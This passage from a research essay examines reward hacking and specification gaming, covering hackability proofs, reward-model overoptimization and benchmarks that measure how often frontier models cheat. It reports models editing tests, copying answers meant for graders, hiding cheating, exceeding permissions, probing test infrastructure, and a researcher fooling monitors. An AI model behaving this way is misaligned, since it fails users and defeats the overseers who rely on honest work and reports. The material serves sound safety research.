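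The proof is simplest if a policy can choose at random between two other policies at the start and then follow the chosen one throughout. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Suppose a third policy is 30% of the way from worst to best under the proxy and 70% of the way under the true reward. An even mixture of the best and worst policies is 50% of the way under both, so it beats the third policy on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward. This would make the functions hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore have the same percentage under both, which means the two functions are equivalent.

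Mixtures also closed the duality gap in the example with models A and B. A class that contains all its mixtures therefore has no relaxation error, but any non-trivial measure of its policies is hackable if it misses even one real distinction between them.

Unhackable proxies are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that on any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on a single line. Along a line, any non-trivial reward steadily rises or steadily falls, so two such rewards rank the policies either identically or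 in reverse.

A network with limited-precision weights can represent only finitely many policies, so the finite result applies to it if its text length is also limited. But the result shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the developer may not have found it. A proxy that is hackable on one set of policies is also hackable on every set that contains it, so enlarging the set can remove unhackable proxies but not add any. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable, but only relative to a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

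*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive, and for safety limits it is stricter than a developer needs. Suppose one policy has measured harm of 0.5 and intended harm of 0.6, and another has measured harm of 0.6 and intended harm of 0.5. The measure is hackable because it ranks the policies in the wrong order, but both meet a limit of 1. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Even in the random version of the cleaning example, a robot that fully optimizes the proxy cleans at least two rooms. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

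### Abrupt shifts in larger networks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when models are trained on flawed measures. They wrote nine such measures, or proxies, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained networks of different widths and depths, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

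In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of these, once the network passed a certain size, its behavior changed and the true reward fell abruptly. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the goal was short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car onto a highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the other cars could keep moving. If 20 cars travel at 30 meters per second while one stands still, their average speed is 28.6, compared with 25 if all 21 slow to 25 to allow the merge. But the passengers in the stopped car never arrive. The larger networks had found a way to score well on the proxy while failing the goal, and tests on small networks would have given little warning of it.

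In the game Riverraid, the proxy rewarded agents for keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skillfully and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. However, some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

These networks were trained for a single task with handwritten rewards. The results show that capacity can lead to either outcome, but how often each occurs depends on which proxies the researchers wrote.

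### Separating the policy from the measure

In RLHF, the policy and the reward model are separate networks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) varied their sizes separately in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies.

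One of their methods, best-of-n, generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The gold score then closely followed

d(α − βd)

which rises to a peak of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Up to the peak, optimizing the proxy also improves the gold score. Beyond it, the proxy score keeps rising while the true quality declines.

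Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak later and higher. For example, if α is 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the peak from d = 5 to d = 10 and doubles its height from 2.5 to 5. The results for reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula but showed the same benefit from larger reward models.

Policy size made much less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score. But both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao and colleagues had thought a larger policy might overoptimize faster.

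A difference between the experiments may explain why this seems to conflict with the phase transitions. Pan and colleagues' larger networks found behavior that the smaller ones didn't. Gao and colleagues compared two policies that could both already write fluently, after each had moved the same distance from its starting point. Extra size may matter more when it makes a new kind of exploit possible.

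Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and warned that the trends might not hold for more capable models, because theirs were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Their gold model also does not capture part of the specification gap, because real people sometimes approve of replies that only appear to be what they want.

### What later experiments changed

Experiments by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) support the finding that the quality of the measure matters more than the size of the policy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained chatbots to answer medical and science questions, using a verifier model to score each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met but that three stronger models all marked as unmet.

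With a weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for the 7-billion-parameter policy. The weak verifier made about seven times as many such errors as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. For instance, both sometimes gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part.

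Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies to solve math problems, rewarding answers that a judge model accepted as correct. Accuracy on new problems did not clearly improve in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge, and it fell sharply in several. Wang measured how much more often the judge accepted wrong answers after training, as a percentage of the largest possible increase. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, this was 98% with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, 82% with a 3-billion one and 37% with a 7-billion one, all from the Qwen2.5 family.

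An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge reached 67% and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge 85%, both worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, so size alone doesn't determine how reliable a judge is. Tripling the size of the policy had no consistent effect. Wang also found no evidence that the difference in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the judge is fooled, though 12 pairings are too few to rule it out.

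Other results on how policy size affects hacking are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found a size threshold in one environment, similar to the phase transitions Pan and colleagues reported. Hacking was substantial in a model with 7 billion parameters and greater in one with 14 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less hacking at larger sizes in models that work with both images and text, but a 32-billion-parameter model trained with an improved reward still hacked in 11.9% of cases.

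Some methods train the chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The same network then both writes replies and judges them, so a larger one may also be a better judge. Canale cites a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one when trained this way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of a reply.

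*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from differences between models, because those models also differ in training, prompting and architecture. That caution seems right for the size of the policy, but improving the measuring model helps more consistently than enlarging the policy.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who discover an exploit usually try to forbid it, but the fix may not last. The main example in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, is an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. As the AI becomes more capable and has more options, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a new drug, then to paying humans to administer heroin. Each patch blocks one plan but leaves the goal that made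 the plan attractive, so the AI next chooses a similar plan that the patch doesn't cover.

The same thing happens in the four-policy example. Suppose the class contains P1, P2 and P3, and a patch raises P3's measured harm from 0.8 to 4. Training returns to P1, and the patch seems to have worked. Now suppose a richer class adds a variant of P3 that the patch doesn't cover, with reward 5.9, measured harm 0.8 and intended harm 3.9. Training picks the variant. A patch that works on one class is therefore not guaranteed to work on a larger one.

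Arbital gives three conditions for the problem. The AI must search for whatever achieves its goal, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the nearby alternatives, and the goal must lack an exact definition. Chess fails the last condition because its rules define winning exactly. The problem also disappears if an acceptable policy scores higher than every exploit, as P4 does.

A comment on the LessWrong post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a historical case. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame and found an unexpectedly powerful way to swap damaged ships with those in the rear. The organizers changed the rules, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new design included a ship that sank itself when damaged so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

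*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested repeated patching with language models in simulated settings, including drug patents and credit cards. Over 100 rounds, the models' best scores leveled off early in most settings, but they kept finding new loopholes. Later outputs often used the same exploit in a form that fit the patch's wording. The paper attributes this to patches that addressed the visible terms of the reward but left the exploit's mechanism intact.

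In a comment on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximizing an explicit goal with ad hoc exceptions seems bound to fail, but doubted that developers would build systems that way. Constrained training does maximize one score subject to a limit on another, but the scores usually come from models trained on human judgments, and those models might generalize better than a list of exceptions.

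### Enlarging the model that does the measuring

The LessWrong post proposes that an AI learn the general rule behind people's corrections instead of following each one literally. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its owner forbids breaking white vases, the robot may next break a blue one. Under the proposal, it would learn not to break any vases. A richer measuring model can represent such a rule, but other rules may fit the same examples. One commenter points out that if people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the data may be that pressing the button produces reward.

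Gao and colleagues' results support using a larger reward model, but in their experiments a larger model only delayed the point at which further optimization became harmful. The reward model also needs enough data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on what data can achieve. In a simplified model, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

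σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and may exploit errors in the proxy.

The square root of log M rises by only about 40% as the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest true reward they could reach followed this pattern closely for proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The reward still rose slowly with more data when the proxy was larger.

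A larger, more accurate verifier also can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. It would just follow the incomplete rubric more closely. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained chatbot, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate and less concise.

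Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that developers can patch any single failure but can't list every possible one in advance. They prove that for a sufficiently capable agent, a safe proxy must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about the true reward. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that an agent could bring about any one specific outcome. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The agent needs to know about many safe outcomes because most of them will be unattainable in the environment it actually faces.

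Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes. That estimate depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare. Suppose the maximum true reward is 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an unrelated goal gives an average true reward of 0.01 with little variation. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, which a few million comparisons could in principle supply. The theorem also assumes that learning one outcome's reward reveals nothing about any other outcome's reward. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups.

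Their alternative is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that even a proxy with little information can improve on having no AI if the agent optimizes it weakly enough. Skalse and colleagues also recommend restricting the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and Arbital suggests permitting only approved kinds of strategy. The KL penalty in language-model training is a mild restriction of this sort, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

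## How often current models meet the wording and miss the intent

Since 2025, researchers have measured specification gaming in commercial language models as well as in small experimental ones. The rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions. Most of these studies compare finished models that differ in several ways, including size, general skill, amount of reinforcement learning, and how much they reason before answering. Any of these could change how often a model cheats, but only size is a proxy for expressiveness.

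### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding problems from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Models are told to put the instructions first, so any program that passes must have cheated. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

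GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are short programming puzzles.

More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, but among the Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7. Part of the general trend may reflect skill at cheating. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote objects that compare as equal to anything. If a weaker model tries something like this and fails, the benchmark doesn't count it as cheating.

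Cheating also depended heavily on the prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest also told it to pass every test, and the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, while o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. A model told to pass every test may reasonably treat that as the user's goal, so the highest rates partly measure confusion about the task. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the main results already used a strict prompt and a looser one raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

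Letting models stop and ask for human help also reduced the rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it helped much less with Opus 4.1.

### General capability

Ordinary tasks usually have an honest solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in environments that also contained shortcuts. In one case, o3 was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, but it instead copied the answers from an index file meant for the grader.

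The table shows some of the results. The harder tasks had more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but offered the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
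| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but only o3 cheated on the standard ones. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which small models returned to cheating when they had fewer honest solutions to learn from. People tend to give stronger models harder work, so a low cheating rate on a fixed set of tasks may not hold in real use.

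In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and had a program record every use. In single-player games, a model could open a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read or edit its opponent's instructions. The 12 models' average rates of shortcut use ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, but each model's rate depended heavily on the kind of shortcut.

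| Model | Open the solution file | Exploit the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edit opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

A developer would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro as the most trustworthy of these four after testing only the bug, but last after testing only the editing of instructions. General skill again predicts little about cheating. Across the 12 models, average cheating correlates with the rate of winning games without cheating at about 0.33. Leaving out Gemma 4 31B, the weakest player, reduces the correlation to about 0.08.

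The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden code by attacking a simulated system within set rules. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the test. It found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. It concludes that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, including training meant to align it with what people want.

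Results from late 2026 fit this view. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan, lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A highly capable model can therefore have a low rate of visible cheating, and models from one developer's current generation can differ by more than ten percentage points.

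### Reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence about training comes from pairs of models that share a starting point. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a data-entry assistant found one of its task files empty and could invent an answer that would pass a loose automatic check.

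They tested four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. If the first model cheated 10% of the time, for example, the second would cheat between 13% and 27% of the time. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned to imitate other models' written reasoning. The other three pairs had increases of at least 56%.

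The models in each pair have essentially the same network, so greater expressiveness can't explain these increases. Unlike in the four-policy example, the set of available policies stayed the same, and further training selected different policies from it.

Cheating rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest the rise was larger in coding because much of the training used coding tasks. They can't tell whether the models learned to cheat during that training or developed a general style of reasoning that makes cheating more likely. Training also made the models more skilled. Some of the earlier models made too little progress on the data-entry task to have a chance to cheat, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of capability.

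Thaman found a much larger difference between DeepSeek-V3 (0.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (13.9%). The two models share an architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning. V3's examples may have taught it to follow instructions as intended, so their absence from R1-Zero's training could explain some of the gap. In one of their pairs, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with R1, a different model from R1-Zero, and found an increase of only 56%.

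Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a high rate. The Claude 4.5 models had the lowest rates in Thaman's study, and Thaman describes their reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training program for safety and helpfulness. The tasks developers reward and the behavior they correct seem to matter, as well as the amount of training.

### Model size

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) come closest to varying only model size. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using the same reinforcement-learning settings. The tasks came from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games that give each agent two scores. Training maximizes the observed reward, while the hidden reward reflects what the designer wanted.

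In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward includes a penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes it. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth across a single arrow.

Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward, with no such gap between the two. After training on Absent Supervisor, the two smallest models' hidden reward stayed near zero, well below their observed reward. At 7 billion parameters, two of the three training runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The gap is therefore about 15 at both sizes by these rounded figures, although Çağatan and Zhao describe it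 as narrower at 14 billion. The larger model did come closer to what the designer wanted, in that its hidden reward was higher.

In Boat Race, the 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Both settled into the back-and-forth trick, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, and training reinforces it before they try anything else. The rewards may also be part of the problem. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the task and earned a hidden reward of about 48. Its observed reward was only 24, barely more than the trick earned, so even a model that tried both strategies would have had little incentive to switch.

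This is only weak evidence about the effect of model size. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks were stopped because of their cost before training had settled. Larger Qwen2.5 models are also more capable, so capability varies along with expressiveness in this comparison.

### Reasoning effort

Many models can reason for more or less time before they act, which changes their behavior without changing their weights. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning settings for six models. For three of them, the settings were 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. All six cheated more at the high setting, but the error bars overlapped for three of the six, and every model cheated less with more reasoning on at least one task. The two Claude models they tested with reasoning switched off cheated at least as often with it off as at any other setting.

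More reasoning could reduce or worsen the problem, since it can help a model work out what the user wants or notice a loophole. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini's hidden reward rose from 12.7 at medium effort to 21.2 at high effort. Training a model to reason can also help in Boat Race. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which is the same size as the Thinking version but doesn't write out long reasoning, had a hidden reward of −9. When the researchers told it to complete laps, it reached 22, less than half of what the Thinking version achieved without that instruction.

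### Why the rates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count. In the main comparison by Roth and colleagues, a session consists of three games, and the rate is the share of sessions in which the model used a shortcut at least once. A model that used a shortcut independently in 5% of games would have a rate of about 14%. In practice the games aren't independent, because a model that has used a shortcut once in a session almost always does so again.

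The studies also gave models different rules. Zhong and colleagues told models which source to trust when the tests and instructions conflicted, while Thaman's prompt described the task and didn't mention cheating. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models they tested but didn't eliminate it. Telling models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, and two of the five cheated less.

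The environment may matter more than any of these. When Thaman restricted access to files and checked intermediate steps, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). Two groups could test the same model on similar work and get very different cheating rates because one left an answer file where the model could read it.

### Cheating that nobody detects

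All these rates cover only the cheating that researchers detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching it in programming tasks: hidden tests, checks for edited test files, and a language model acting as a judge. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Detection is harder in larger projects. Language-model monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42 to 65% on their SWE-bench tasks.

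Thaman's program flagged cheating from records of each model's actions, and a manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed cases. But if 6% of unflagged runs contained cheating, a sample of 50 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. Several models in the study have reported rates below 1%, so undetected cheating could make up more of their true rates than the cheating the program found.

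AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Undetected cheating also distorts measures of capability. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

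| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates reliable. Excluding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle figure has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which could create an apparent link between capability and cheating or hide a real one.

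METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes cheating among apparently successful runs on long tasks, and says that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions in its evaluations that METR judged to be cheating, probably alongside other attempts that failed.

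Low rates, such as those Gray Swan reported for the GPT-6.2 models, can therefore mean either that the developer trained the model to behave as intended or that training taught it to cheat in ways that tests don't catch. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that a large drop in visible misbehavior in future models could make it more concerned for this reason. Gray Swan's published rates contain no evidence that the GPT-6.2 models learned to cheat undetected, but they can't rule this out.

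### What the tests can establish

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates studies on whether they measure what they are meant to, whether they cover all of it, and whether the results carry over to real use. It rates the evidence that models engage in reward hacking as "weakly plausible," its second-strongest rating for supporting evidence. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that reward hacking is unlikely.

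The rating is based on only two studies, from 2024 and 2025. The reviewers stopped searching in August 2025, so they didn't assess any of the studies in this section. The newer studies cover more models and more kinds of task, and use more automatic detection, but the same three questions apply to them.

It can be hard to tell from scores alone whether a test measures gaming at all. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, an agent should not try to avoid being shut down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking looked safe because it got a high hidden reward, but it did so by mistaking the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect. A model may also look unsafe because it broke a rule it never understood.

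The range of tasks tested has grown less than the number of studies. Most tasks still involve code, files or games, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that their settings leave out long programming projects. The table of planted shortcuts showed that results from one setting are a poor guide to results in another.

How well the results carry over to real use is also uncertain. Researchers often plant the shortcuts themselves, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently from one that doesn't. The models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested rarely said they suspected a test, but they may have sometimes suspected one without saying so. METR has catalogued 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, and 24 came from public documents, mostly describing what METR believes was real use. These incidents show that such behavior occurs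 outside tests, but we can't estimate its rate from them because nobody knows how many runs had no incident.

### When the same rate does more harm

AISI argues that cheating could have worse consequences as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. Suppose two agents each try to cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs. The weaker one succeeds undetected 10 times and causes 1 unit of harm each time, for a total of 10. The stronger one succeeds 40 times and causes 5 units each time, for a total of 200. To bring the stronger agent's total down to 10, its developer would have to cut its rate of attempts from 10% to 0.5%.

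The argument is sound if more capable models are better at avoiding detection or can do more damage when they succeed. One of AISI's tests makes this plausible. A configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach AISI's test infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against a less secure system. A model that didn't know how to do this would have failed the task harmlessly.

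Current evidence on avoiding detection is more mixed. In 5 of METR's 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A test with a human suggests what a more capable model might do. A METR researcher playing the part of an AI model inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, according to METR. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, roughly as they can read the reasoning a model writes out.

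Harm also depends on what an agent can access, and a developer can limit its access to files, networks and money however capable it is. Thaman's results suggest that simple restrictions can prevent much of the cheating with little downside. AISI's argument therefore doesn't show that harm must rise with capability, but it does show that a limit on the frequency of cheating is a poor safety constraint. In the chatbot problem at the start, the cost c should reflect how much damage an action does instead of counting every violation as 1.

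### An experiment that would isolate expressiveness

None of these studies varies what a model can represent while keeping everything else fixed. An experiment could do this with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The addition to each layer is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how the layer can change. Every change possible at rank 4 is also possible at rank 64, so the model classes are nested. Training at each rank would start from the same model, with the same knowledge and skill.

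Researchers would train a copy at each rank with the same reinforcement learning, prompts and reasoning budget. The tasks would need a hidden reward that can be computed exactly, as in the gridworlds, and planted exploits that a program can detect, as in the games of Roth and colleagues. The starting model should find both the honest solution and the exploit at least occasionally. Otherwise, the results would mostly show which of the two it happened to discover.

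Training would also include a safety constraint, such as a limit on average measured harm, enforced with a multiplier. At each rank, the researchers would record how far the model exceeded that limit and how much harm it caused in the intended sense. The duality theorems predict that the excess will tend to shrink as the model class gets richer, at least where their premises hold. If harm in the intended sense grew at the same time, extra expressiveness would be narrowing the relaxation gap while widening the specification gap. If both fell, the richer class would be yielding policies like P4, which achieve more reward without hidden harm.

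Models trained at higher ranks may learn faster, so the researchers should tune the learning rate separately for each rank and compare models both after equal training and at equal measured reward. To distinguish a cheating rate of 10% from one of 13%, they would need about 1,800 independent test runs per group, for the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need several training runs at each rank, because all the tests of one trained model reflect whatever strategy it happened to learn.

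Experiments with LoRA can't test what happens when a larger network learns more from the start. A second experiment could use the Pythia models, which all had the same training data, and stop the larger ones early so that every size begins reinforcement learning with similar skill. Models matched on one test might still differ on others, so the results would be less conclusive than those from LoRA, but they would cover a much wider range of expressiveness.
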